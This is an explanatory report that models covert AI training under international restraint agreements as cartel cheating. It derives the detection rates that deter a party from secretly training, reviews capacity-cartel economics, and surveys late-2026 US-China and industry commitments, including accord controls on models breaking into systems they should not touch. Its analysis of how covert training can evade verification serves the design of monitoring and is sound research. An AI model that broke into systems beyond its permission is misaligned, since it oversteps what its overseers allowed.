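# Cartel Collusion with Capacity Accumulation as a Model for Covert AI Training

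## Cartels, cheating and covert AI training

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition, usually by keeping prices high or output low, and share the extra profit. Antitrust law in most countries forbids such agreements, so a member cannot sue another for breaking one. Economists have spent decades studying when cartels can hold together without courts, mostly to help regulators break them up.

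States and AI laboratories could be in a similar position if they made a restraint agreement, which is an agreement to limit AI training or the means for it. Each party would give up something it wants, and no court could make a great power keep its word. A party could cheat through covert training, which is AI training that breaks the agreement and that the party hides from the others. The most similar cartels are those whose members cheat by secretly building plants or winning customers. Those firms keep part of the gain after their rivals find out, much as a party that had secretly trained a model would still have the model.

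### How a cartel holds without a court

If two firms sell an identical product at the same unit cost and compete on price, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost and neither earns more than a normal return. If both charge the monopoly price instead, they earn, say, $10 million a month between them, or $5 million each. If one of them then cuts its price by a cent, it takes every customer and nearly all of the $10 million for that month.

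What restrains it is the thought of the following months. Under grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until cheating is found and never again afterwards, the rival responds by pricing at cost for good, and the cheater's profit drops to zero. How much that threat weighs depends on the discount factor, the weight a party gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, written δ. At a δ of 0.9, a dollar next month counts for 90 cents now and a dollar the month after for 81. A firm that stays honest therefore values its future, in millions of dollars, at

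$$5 + 5\delta + 5\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-\delta}$$

while a firm that cheats gets 10 and then nothing. Honesty pays when 5/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which means a δ of at least 1/2. At 0.4 the honest stream comes to $8.3 million and the firm cheats. At 0.9 it comes to $50 million and the firm leaves its price alone.

This is the base case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition directorate. The report also shows that with n equal members the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, because each member has a smaller share to lose and more customers to steal. So three firms need a δ of 0.67, and six need 0.83.

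These thresholds are easy to meet. An interest rate of 1% a month implies a δ of about 0.99, at which the profits from honoring the agreement are worth $500 million, against a one-time $10 million from cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that two firms can keep colluding until the interest rate per period passes 100%. Impatience rarely breaks a cartel in this model because the model assumes that the rival sees a price cut immediately.

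Real cheaters are more discreet. Suppose the firm keeps its list price but offers quiet rebates to a few large buyers, which lifts its profit from $5 million to $8 million a month while the rival blames a slow market. Whether this is profitable depends on the detection rate p, the probability per month that the others find the cheating or, for AI, the covert training. If p is 10%, the cheater lasts ten months on average. At a δ of 0.99, its secret rebates are then worth about $73 million, far less than the $500 million from complying. The rebates pay only if p falls below roughly 0.6% a month, which means an average of nearly fourteen years before detection. The rival can also mistake a real slump for cheating. A finding of cheating against a party that complied is a false alarm, and under grim trigger one false alarm ends the cartel.

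The two-firm example is a special case of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any cooperative outcome in a repeated game, where the same players face the same choices over and over. The theorem establishes that cooperation can be stable, but an endless price war is just as stable. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economists can use theory to list an industry's possible equilibria, but so far not to predict which one will emerge.

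They also set two conditions that any threat of retaliation must meet. The loss must be large enough to deter, and retaliating must be in the other firms' interest once the breach has happened. Returning to ordinary competition meets the second condition, since self-interested firms would do that anyway, but the loss may be too small to deter. Harsher punishments impose larger losses but are less credible. Firms can set prices too low to earn a normal profit for a while, or they can target the offender. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, shipping lines were alleged to have chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with one company.

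### What a cheater keeps

The profit from a secret rebate is a flow that arrives month by month and stops when the rival finds out and matches the price. A factory is a stock that a firm accumulates and still owns after its rivals find out.

Suppose the firm secretly builds a plant instead of handing out rebates, and again earns $8 million a month while the secret holds. Discovery still starts a price war, but the cheater now clears $4 million a month during it, perhaps because the new plant is cheaper to run or the rival is too small to serve the whole market. With a 10% detection rate and a δ of 0.99, cheating is worth about $437 million, compared with $73 million for the rebates and $500 million for honesty. If the cheater clears $5 million a month after discovery, cheating is worth about $528 million and the cartel fails. Better detection would not prevent this. Even if the rival finds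 the plant after one month, the cheater earns $8 million and then a stream worth $495 million, for a total of $503 million, slightly more than honesty.

Those figures assume a plant that never wears out, which overstates the gain from cheating. But the profit the cheater keeps changes the problem. The folk theorem offers little reassurance here, because its basic version assumes that the game is the same every month, and building a plant changes the game.

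Recent work on real capacity cartels also suggests that their effects can last. CCLE (2026), a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, summarises a model by Thomas Fagart and Willem Boshoff in which firms collude on capacity, as when steel producers close blast furnaces together or airlines agree not to add seats. In the summary's words, "Unlike prices, capacity has memory." Investment in the model is partly irreversible, so the cartel's choices can push the industry onto a different long-run path, and depending on demand the effect may last indefinitely. This can throw off standard estimates of cartel damages by as much as 40%, because those methods treat the market before or after the cartel as a clean competitive benchmark. The cartel leaves a shortage that all its members created, while the cheater leaves a surplus that one member hid, but the persistence still carries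 over, and it does not depend on whether capacity rose or fell.

Customers are also a stock, though in a looser sense. Buyers who switch supplier during a secret campaign sign contracts and get used to the new firm, so many stay after the campaign ends. A formula from Ivaldi and colleagues can be used to work out how this affects a cartel that tries to re-form. When the smaller of two firms has a market share s, it keeps to the agreement only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. This threshold is 0.5 at an even split, but it rises to 0.7 if cheating has left the shares at 70 to 30, and the victim becomes the member most tempted to cheat next. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because unequal shares usually reflect a deeper difference in costs or products.

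Fershtman and Pakes (1999), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, built that deeper difference into the model. Their firms enter, invest, fall behind and leave the industry. Collusion becomes hard to sustain when one firm falls behind its competitors. A firm close to leaving has little future profit to lose, so the threat of retaliation barely deters it. The stronger firms know this and are tempted to cut prices first to push it out. A gap in stocks can therefore break up a cartel even if no firm cheated to create it.

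### The comparison with AI

Covert training leaves behind a capability stock of model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), methods and know-how. When the other parties discover the training run, they may be able to stop it, but stopping it does not get rid of the model. The table shows how the parts of the cartel model correspond to covert AI training.

| In a cartel | Under AI restraint | What the two have in common |
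|---|---|---|
| Firm | Party (a state or a laboratory) | Does well if all hold back, and better still if only the others do |
| Price agreement | Restraint agreement | Holds only while each side expects the other to keep it |
| Hidden plant | Covert training | Leaves a stock that outlasts discovery |
| Audit | Verification | Sets the chance per month that a secret comes out |
| Price war | Resumed race | Punishes the cheater and also costs the punishers |

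The comparison in the top row depends on both sides preferring cooperation to competition. Two firms always prefer shared monopoly profit to none, but it is an open question whether two governments would both rather slow down together than race. This is one of several places where the comparison may fail.

An antitrust authority studies what makes collusion easy in order to remove it, while someone drafting an agreement to restrain AI can use the same literature to learn which conditions to create. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that few competitors, frequent interaction and a transparent market all make collusion easier, and a drafter can try to arrange some of these. They also list innovative markets among those where collusion is difficult, which is an obstacle to restraining AI that drafting cannot remove.

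### What parties had agreed by December 2026

No restraint agreement in the strict sense appears to be in force as of early December 2026. There are talks, a planned warning channel and voluntary promises, but none of them caps how much AI training anyone does.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American name for it uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) prints both governments' texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name. They provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two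 sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). According to the same article, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is some evidence that the top row of the table does not hold for him.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That promise concerns how AI is used, and breaking it would not by itself add to anyone's capability stock. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for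 coordination to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. Such rules limit the means for training, but one side imposes them on the other. Neither government has promised to limit its own training, so there is no training agreement for either to cheat on yet.

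Inside the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September; Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), lists four layers:

- internal controls that track model behaviour during training and deployment
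- internal teams that check those controls
- third-party auditors
- an independent committee of the board

The firm also notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding." Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These measures concern how models behave, for instance whether they break into systems they should not touch. They don't limit how fast models improve, so the companies are hiring auditors before agreeing on the equivalent of a cartel's price.

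In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps, starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access to each company. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. He also conceded that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging." The likely obstacle is antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is legally similar to a cartel.

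His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, though he still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If those gaps are right, a few months of covert training could change who leads. The delay does not bind other companies, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same article reports that Sam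 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Either proposal could become the basis of a restraint agreement, but for now each is only one company's position.

### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone judging whether a proposed restraint agreement would hold has to work through the following. The order matters, because each answer feeds the next.

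1. Would every party rather that all hold back than that all race? If so, how much does each stand to gain from covert training, how heavily does it weigh the future, and what detection rate would keep it honest?
2. Once a cheater has a lead, the amount by which its capability stock exceeds the others', does a resumed race still hurt it? Would the others go through with one?
3. How quickly must the others find covert training, and how many false alarms will they put up with for the sake of speed?
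4. Should the agreement limit training, or the chips that training needs, or both?
5. What happens to the lead after discovery? The others might manage a rollback, which removes some or all of it. Otherwise they have to wait, and what counts is the half-life of the lead, the time in which half of it disappears once they are catching up.
6. Have real cartels with secret plants and poached customers behaved as the models predict?
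7. Where does AI differ from a cartel by enough to change the answers above?

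## Calculating how much detection restraint needs

A party considering covert training weighs the lead it would gain against the future benefits of the agreement. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends largely on how long that lead would last, and is much lower for a lead that fades in weeks than for one that lasts for years.

### What a covert trainer keeps

The weights are the most obvious thing left over, and because they are a file, they don't wear out. Factories do, so *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2008) lets capacity depreciate in every period of its model of two competing firms. Weights lose value only when other parties get a model as good, which may take a few months in an open race. Under a restraint agreement the others have stopped training, so a hidden model could stay ahead for as long as nobody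 knows about it.

Methods for building AI models leak. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how this usually happens. Researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a rival's innovation from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, some with several times less computing power. This may be partly a "four minute mile" effect, in which the news that something is possible leads others to work hard on repeating it. Discovering a covert training run could have the same effect, even if inspectors never learned how the cheater did it.

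Staff know-how includes everything the team has learned about what fails. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy from the leaders, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. This suggests that finding out what works is a large part of the cost of developing a model, and a team can't be made to forget what it has learned. The knowledge spreads when people move, but they may not move much between rival states. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

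Covert training also leaves data, including text that the secret model has written. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's output, a technique known loosely as distillation. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. One of the resulting models, with about a fifth of R1's active parameters, scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored only 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. So a cheater that deleted its weights but kept a file of outputs could rebuild part of what it had. Such a file presumably stops being useful once other parties have models that write better training data.

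### How fast a lead disappears

The calculation summarizes all of this in one number, the half-life of the lead. Nobody has measured it for covert training. The nearest available figure is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed models.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that lag at four months on average. For each day since the start of January, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

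Other measurements spread widely around that figure:

- On 3 December the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo were 93 and 177 days behind the closed frontier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
- Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four months to 14, as Epoch AI calculated.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, and placed it about eight months behind. On DeepSeek's own figures it was about two months behind.

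Even an exact lag would be only a rough guide to the half-life, because the leaders and followers are both advancing. By Epoch AI's figures, open models have stayed three or four months behind since 2023 because both they and the leading models kept improving. If the leaders had stopped, the gap would have closed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a way to connect the two numbers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances through both its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. In his main example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

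By the same reasoning, a four-month lag is consistent with a wide range of half-lives for the gap. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace, and all its progress comes from diffusion. It must gain one month's progress each month from a gap of four, so diffusion closes a quarter of the gap a month. If the two sides' own research then runs at the same speed, so that only diffusion narrows the gap, the half-life is about 2.8 months. If diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, it closes only an eighth of the gap a month, and the half-life is 5.5 months. If it supplies a fifth, the half-life is about 14 months. In Gan's example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month, which implies a half-life of about 6.5 months, but he fitted that rate to a scenario and did not measure it.

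A covert lead may also erode differently from a public one. Followers can train on the outputs of a released model, but a cheater would not release its model. The cheater could use its better model to speed up its own research, which might make the lead grow. But many of the open developers on which the four-month figure is based are short of computing power. Two great powers might be better matched, so the victim of a breach could catch up faster than those developers do. Four months is a reasonable starting half-life, but the result has to be checked against much longer ones, including the case where the lead never fades.

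### Deriving the condition

Suppose each party gets a payoff of c a month while everyone holds back and r a month once they race, with c greater than r. One month of covert training produces a lead that is worth v in that month and loses a share d of its value every month after. The others detect the training with probability p, and if they do, they follow grim trigger and race from the next month on.

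Take the gain first. Next month the lead is worth (1 − d)v, and the party discounts that by δ. The month after, it is worth (1 − d)²v, discounted by δ². Adding up all the months gives the total worth of the lead, V:

$$V = v + \delta(1-d)v + \delta^2(1-d)^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-\delta(1-d)}$$

If the others find the training, the cheater gets r instead of c in every later month, so it loses c − r each time. The loss starts next month and never ends. Its value today is

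$$\frac{\delta(c-r)}{1-\delta}$$

Discovery happens with probability p, so the expected loss is p times this amount. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$\frac{\delta p(c-r)}{1-\delta} \ge V$$

Solving for p gives the detection rate that an agreement needs:

$$p \ge \frac{(1-\delta)V}{\delta(c-r)}$$

The cheater gets V whether or not the others find the training. If the others could also remove some of the lead, V and the required p would both be smaller.

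The condition also covers a party that plans to keep training until the others catch it. Each additional month brings another lead worth V and the same risk of losing the agreement, so a party that wouldn't expect to gain overall from one month of covert training wouldn't expect to gain from continuing.

The secret rebates described earlier are the special case in which the gain disappears after a month, so d is 1 and V equals v. With the figures from that example, the formula gives the same threshold of 0.6%.

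### A worked example

Let c be 10, r be 6, v be 2 and δ be 0.99. Racing then lowers each party's payoff by 4 a month forever, a loss with a present value of 396. If the lead lasts only one month, V is 2 and the required detection rate is 2/396, or about 0.5%.

With a half-life of four months, the lead shrinks by 15.9% a month (0.841⁴ ≈ 0.5). V is then 2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.841), or about 11.9, and the required rate rises to 3.0%. The table gives the results for longer half-lives and for a more patient party.

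| How long the lead lasts | V at δ = 0.99 | Required p at δ = 0.99 | Required p at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Half-life of four months | 11.9 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Half-life of twelve months | 30.5 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Half-life of two years | 52.4 | 13.2% | 1.7% |
| Forever | 200 | 50.5% | 50% |

At a detection rate of 0.5% a month, a party could train covertly for more than sixteen years, on average, before the others noticed. The average falls to almost three years at 3.0%, about thirteen months at 7.7%, and two months at 50.5%. Inspections that are adequate when a lead fades would be far too weak if the lead were permanent.

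These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Nobody has measured what restraint, a race or a month's lead is worth to a government, and it's not clear how anyone could. Multiplying c, r and v by a thousand would not change any percentage in the table, because the result depends on v only through its ratio to c − r. That ratio is one half here, so a month of covert training yields a lead worth half of what restraint is worth over racing, month for month. Someone applying the condition needs a view on that ratio, the half-life and δ, but not on the absolute values of c, r and v.

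### Why patience stops helping

A δ of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year, which is impatient for a state. At 0.999 the rate is 1.2% a year, and the future loss from a race grows from 396 to 3,996. If the lead fades with a four-month half-life, nearly all of the gain arrives within two years, so the extra patience raises the gain, V, only from 11.9 to 12.5. The required detection rate therefore falls about tenfold, from 3.0% to 0.3%.

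A permanent lead pays out over the same endless stretch of months as the punishment. When the party becomes ten times more patient, the loss from racing grows tenfold and so does the value of the lead, from 200 to 2,000. The two effects cancel. With d equal to zero, the condition reduces to

$$p \ge \frac{v}{\delta(c-r)}$$

As δ approaches 1, the detection needed for restraint falls toward v/(c − r), which is 50% in the example, and more patience can't push it below that. The folk theorem is reassuring only if the gain from cheating is small relative to the value of future cooperation.

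If v exceeds δ(c − r), the formula gives a required detection rate above 100%. In the example, raising v from 2 to 4 raises the required rate to 101%. Even if the others found every covert training run in the month it happened, the party would still cheat, because it would gain 4 a month from the lead and lose 4 a month from the race, and the gain would start a month earlier. The hidden plant broke the cartel for much the same reason. Better inspection can't make such an agreement hold, so its drafters would have to make the lead smaller or shorter, or make the race worse relative to restraint.

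A fading lead is much less of a threat to deterrence. With a half-life of four months and a δ of 0.99, certain discovery would deter unless v exceeded 66, and the total payoff from restraint is only 10 a month.

### Which assumptions matter most

The condition must hold for each party separately, so the most tempted party determines the detection rate the agreement needs. A party that expects to win a race has an r close to its c. If one side values the race at 9 instead of 6, it loses only 1 a month when restraint ends, and every required rate is four times as high. The required p is 12% if the lead has a four-month half-life and 31% if it has a twelve-month half-life. If the lead is permanent, no detection rate will restrain that side. President Trump's wish to preserve American leadership in AI suggests that a party could plausibly value the race this highly.

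The formula assumes that the lead starts to fade immediately, but parties that are keeping their promises won't be trying to catch up unless they discover the secret training. Suppose instead that the lead fades with a half-life of four months if the others find the training, and stays at full value if they don't. The expected gain is then a mixture of 11.9 and 200, and the required detection rate rises from 3.0% to about 34%. At a twelve-month half-life it is about 35%, so the half-life hardly matters, because most of the cheater's expected gain comes from the lead that nobody knows about. Some of that lead would probably leak anyway through departing staff, and inspectors who could still find an old training run in later months would lower the required rate. Even so, the 3.0% in the table is best read as the favourable case.

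Longer training runs, by contrast, lower the detection rate that restraint needs. In the example, a single month of covert training secures the whole lead, so the others have only one chance to notice. Suppose instead that the same permanent lead requires a six-month run, and that a run the others interrupt is worth nothing. The cheater must then stay undetected for the first five months to gain anything, and it risks losing the agreement in each of the six. The required detection rate falls from 50.5% to about 6.8% a month.

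Testing one month at a time can also give the wrong answer for long runs. If the first month of a six-month run yields nothing, any detection rate above zero deters a party from cheating for that month alone, but the party may still gain from cheating for all six. When a lead matters only past some threshold, the calculation has to cover the whole covert programme.

Gan calculates a detection rate from a game with a single round and no grim trigger. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. After a timely finding, the other country can restart, which reduces the cheater's 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a timely finding reaches about 32%, because a 68% chance of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out to 2.5, the same as pausing. If the other country has twelve months to respond,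 that takes about 0.032 findings a month.

The similarity to the 3.0% in the table is a coincidence, because the payoffs in both examples are invented and the punishments differ. A timely finding wipes out the cheater's advantage in Gan's game, while in the repeated game the cheater keeps its lead but loses the agreement. In both calculations, though, deterrence can work with fairly weak monitoring when the lead is temporary or the others have time to respond.

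They also fail under similar conditions. If two countries have equal capability and any lead is decisive, Gan finds that no finite amount of monitoring deters a breakout, because the cheater is ahead as soon as it starts. If a lead becomes decisive only after a year's worth of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals can at least begin.

He also points out that a detection rate can be high enough to deter cheating without making it fail. At his threshold, a secret advance still succeeds about 68% of the time. Similarly, at the table's rate of 3.0% a month, a party that trained covertly for a year would have a 69% chance of escaping notice. The threshold restrains a party that has these payoffs and weighs them in this way. A reckless government, or one that has underestimated the inspectors, might train covertly anyway, and drafters who worry about that need a much higher rate than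 the condition gives.

The cost of inspection also puts an upper limit on p. A party will not pay more for monitoring than it gains from restraint, which is 4 a month in the worked example. In Gan's model, each country pays for monitoring at the start, and neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. That is above the 0.032 needed for deterrence. If monitoring costs twice as much, the most they will pay for falls below 0.032 and the two countries never sign.

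## Checking whether punishment still hurts after cheating

The detection rates in the worked example depend on two assumptions about what happens after cheating is discovered. The cheater gets the same payoff r from a resumed race whether or not it starts ahead, and the other parties always resume the race. Economists have tested both assumptions for firms that collude while holding durable capital, and in several of their models a firm that has already built its plant loses little in a price war.

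### When the cheater builds before the punishment starts

Feuerstein and Gersbach (2003), in *Is capital a collusion device?*, study two firms that sell an identical product, choose how much to produce and enforce their cartel by grim trigger. They compare capital that a firm can get rid of at will with irreversible capital, which it must pay for indefinitely. Irreversible capital makes cheating less attractive because the cheater must keep paying for its extra plant. It also makes the punishment milder because the cheater can install a lot of capacity before the punishment begins. They find that the second effect is stronger and that collusion breaks down at realistic interest rates. In the simple pricing model, two firms could collude at interest rates of up to 100% per period.

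An invented example shows how the punishment loses its force. Suppose the price in dollars is 16 minus the two firms' combined output in thousands of units, and each unit of capacity costs $4 a month. The cartel earns the most when each firm makes 3,000 units, which gives a price of $10 and a profit of $18,000 a month per firm. If the firms competed instead, each would make 4,000 units and earn $16,000.

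If capacity is reversible, a cheater does best by making 4,500 units. The cheater then earns $20,250 for one month and $16,000 a month afterwards, so staying honest is more profitable at any δ above about 0.53.

Now suppose capacity is permanent and the cheater doubles its plant to 6,000 units. The price falls to $7, and the cheater earns 6,000 × $3 = $18,000, the same as before. The victim's profit halves to $9,000, but its most profitable response is to keep making 3,000 units. It has no reason to expand, so the price war never gets worse for the cheater.

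A slightly smaller plant is better still. With later months weighted by δ, the cheater's best average monthly profit, in thousands of dollars, is

$$\frac{9(3-\delta)^2}{2(2-\delta)}$$

This is above 18 whenever (1 − δ)² is above zero, so cheating is profitable at every δ below 1. The gain is small, less than a dollar a month at a δ of 0.99. The firms could remove the incentive to cheat by accepting lower cartel profits. At a δ of 0.9, if each firm made 3,200 units, the most profitable breach would earn a firm exactly as much as complying. But that cartel would fail if the breach stayed secret for two months instead of one.

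Feuerstein and Gersbach state in their published abstract that irreversibility makes collusion harder, but Fagart's master's thesis, *Collusion in an investment game* (2011), describes them as finding that it makes collusion easier. Fagart's more useful comment is that their model is more a problem of commitment than of optimal investment, because firms pay for capacity each period but pay nothing to install it.

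AI has nearly the opposite pattern of costs. A large training run is expensive up front, so preparing for a race costs the cheater more than in Feuerstein and Gersbach's model. Afterwards, storing the weights costs almost nothing, although running the model and keeping the team together still cost money. The lasting expense that makes cheating less attractive to a firm is therefore smaller here, while the punishment is still softer.

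A party that discovers covert training has to choose its best response to a rival that is already ahead. If that response is to give up some markets or military uses of AI and spend the money elsewhere, the cheater can anticipate it, and the threatened race will hurt the cheater less than the agreement assumed. Suppose the others' retreat raises the cheater's payoff in the race from 6 to 8 a month, not counting the value of the lead itself. The cheater then loses half as much when restraint ends, so the required detection rate at a four-month half-life doubles from 3.0% to 6.0%. The comparison with cartels would fail if the others responded to a lead by spending more. Firms that choose quantities normally produce less when a rival produces more, but a government that finds itself behind may well do the opposite.

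### When the cheater becomes the largest party

*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) studies price competition between firms with fixed, unequal capacities. Each buyer wants one unit and will pay up to 1 for it, and production costs nothing. Buyers go to the cheapest firm first, and those it can't serve go to the next cheapest.

Take a market of 100 buyers and two firms that can each serve 60. Under the cartel both charge 1 and sell to 50 buyers. A cheater that shaves its price sells to 60. The victim can retaliate by selling its own 60 units at a very low price, but 40 buyers will be left over, and the cheater can charge them the full price. However hard the victim fights, the cheater can earn 40 a month. Honesty pays if

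$$50 \ge 60(1-\delta) + 40\delta$$

which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

Suppose one firm then secretly adds capacity for 30 more buyers, making the capacities 90 and 60. Compte and colleagues show that a cartel is easiest to sustain when its members divide the market in proportion to capacity, so the larger firm would now get 60 buyers and the smaller one 40. The larger firm could still earn 40 in a price war, but it would sell to 90 buyers if it cheated again. The condition becomes 60 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 40δ, and the required δ rises to 0.6.

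In general, if the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, the required δ is the largest firm's share of total capacity, here 60/120 and then 90/150. Each firm's capacity counts only up to the size of the market, since a firm can't sell to more buyers than there are. If the smaller firms can serve everyone, they can drive the largest firm's profit to zero, and the required δ is 1 − M/K, where M is the number of buyers and K is total capacity with the same cap on each firm. The table applies both formulas to a market of 100.

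| Capacities | What the largest firm can still earn in a price war | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 90 and 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 100 or more, and 60 | 40 | 0.63 |
| 90 and 30 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 60, 60 and 60 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 90, 60 and 60 | 0 | 0.52 |

The extra plant makes the next breach more tempting, but it doesn't protect the cheater in a price war, because what the cheater can still earn depends on the victim's capacity. If the cheater's gain comes at the victim's expense, as in the row with 90 and 30, the extra plant also protects the cheater. A covert programme that hired away the other side's researchers, or got hold of chips the other side needed, would have a similar effect.

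All of these thresholds are well below 0.99, so a difference in size would not by itself stop patient parties from renewing an agreement. It matters more for a government that gives less weight to the future because it expects to lose office soon. A third party with a substantial programme makes an agreement easier to sustain. When one of three equal firms expands from 60 to 90, the other two can still serve the whole market, and the required δ is 0.52, compared with 0.60 for two firms.

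But more parties help only if they are strong enough to take part in the punishment. Compte and colleagues apply their analysis to Nestlé's takeover of the bottled-water company Perrier in 1992. By their estimates, Perrier could have supplied the French market more than twice over, while Nestlé and BSN, the other large producer, could each supply about a third of it. Their formula implies that the merger would have made collusion harder despite leaving fewer firms, raising the required δ from about 0.59 to 0.74 unless the merged firm gave up some of its springs.

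A large firm may also be reluctant to punish a small one, because punishing means keeping its own prices low, and the firm with the most to sell loses the most. If a minor party to a restraint agreement trained covertly, the leading party might decide that the remedy would hurt it more than the breach. But small parties may be less likely to cheat. *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, a CESifo working paper, finds that a firm with limited capacity has little incentive to deviate when firms compete on quantity. The large firms may even leave it out of the cartel.

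### Idle capacity as a threat

Firms need spare capacity to flood the market after a breach, so a cartel may hold together because its members keep some plants idle. Davidson and Deneckere (1990), in *Excess Capacity and Collusion*, build on a model by Benoit and Krishna in which firms choose their capacity and then compete repeatedly on price. Benoit and Krishna had shown that every collusive equilibrium involves excess capacity. Davidson and Deneckere consider a form of semicollusion in which firms collude on price but compete on capacity. In their 1986 working paper of the same title, they found excess capacity in every equilibrium except those that mimic ordinary one-off competition. Idle capacity always fell when collusion weakened.

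The capacity that lets a firm punish others also helps it cheat. *Competition and Collusion with Strategic Inventories* (Ashfaq, Toxvaerd and Wei, 2026) studies both effects for firms that stockpile production inputs. A larger stockpile lets a firm both break the agreement and punish others on a larger scale, so collusion doesn't become steadily easier or harder as stocks grow. Still, firms in the model may hold costly stocks that they never use, and different firms may hold different amounts, because this helps sustain the agreement.

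Other work is less favourable to the view that idle capacity sustains collusion. According to *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints*, models of this kind ignore whether each firm wants to belong to the cartel, and once that condition is included, large cartels can't survive periods of high excess capacity. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Normann and Fonseca ran laboratory markets with two or three sellers and varied the sellers' capacity. For a given number of sellers, more capacity led to lower prices. This counts against spare capacity supporting high prices, but the experimenters set the capacities, so the sellers could not build up a reserve as a warning.

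For AI, the equivalent would be chips and staff that a party keeps ready but doesn't use for training. A party that had such a reserve when it discovered covert training could begin catching up without first buying chips and assembling a team. The reserve would deter a breach only if the others knew about it beforehand. Its owner could also use it to train covertly, so inspectors would have more to watch.

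### Fighting until one firm remains

The price wars described so far reduce a firm's profit, but the firm survives them. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) adds the possibility of bankruptcy, and under certain conditions patient firms then can't collude at all.

Each firm in the model has a level of financial strength that varies at random and that everyone can see. A firm may go permanently bankrupt after a run of low profits. Any firm can start a price war and continue it until either it or all its rivals are bankrupt. A stronger firm is more likely to survive, and a sole survivor earns the monopoly profit from then on.

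Let π_M be the monopoly profit, π_C the most that n firms can earn together, and α* the chance that a firm at its strongest, facing rivals at their weakest, wins a price war that it starts. Wiseman's condition is

$$\alpha^* \pi_M > \frac{\pi_C}{n}$$

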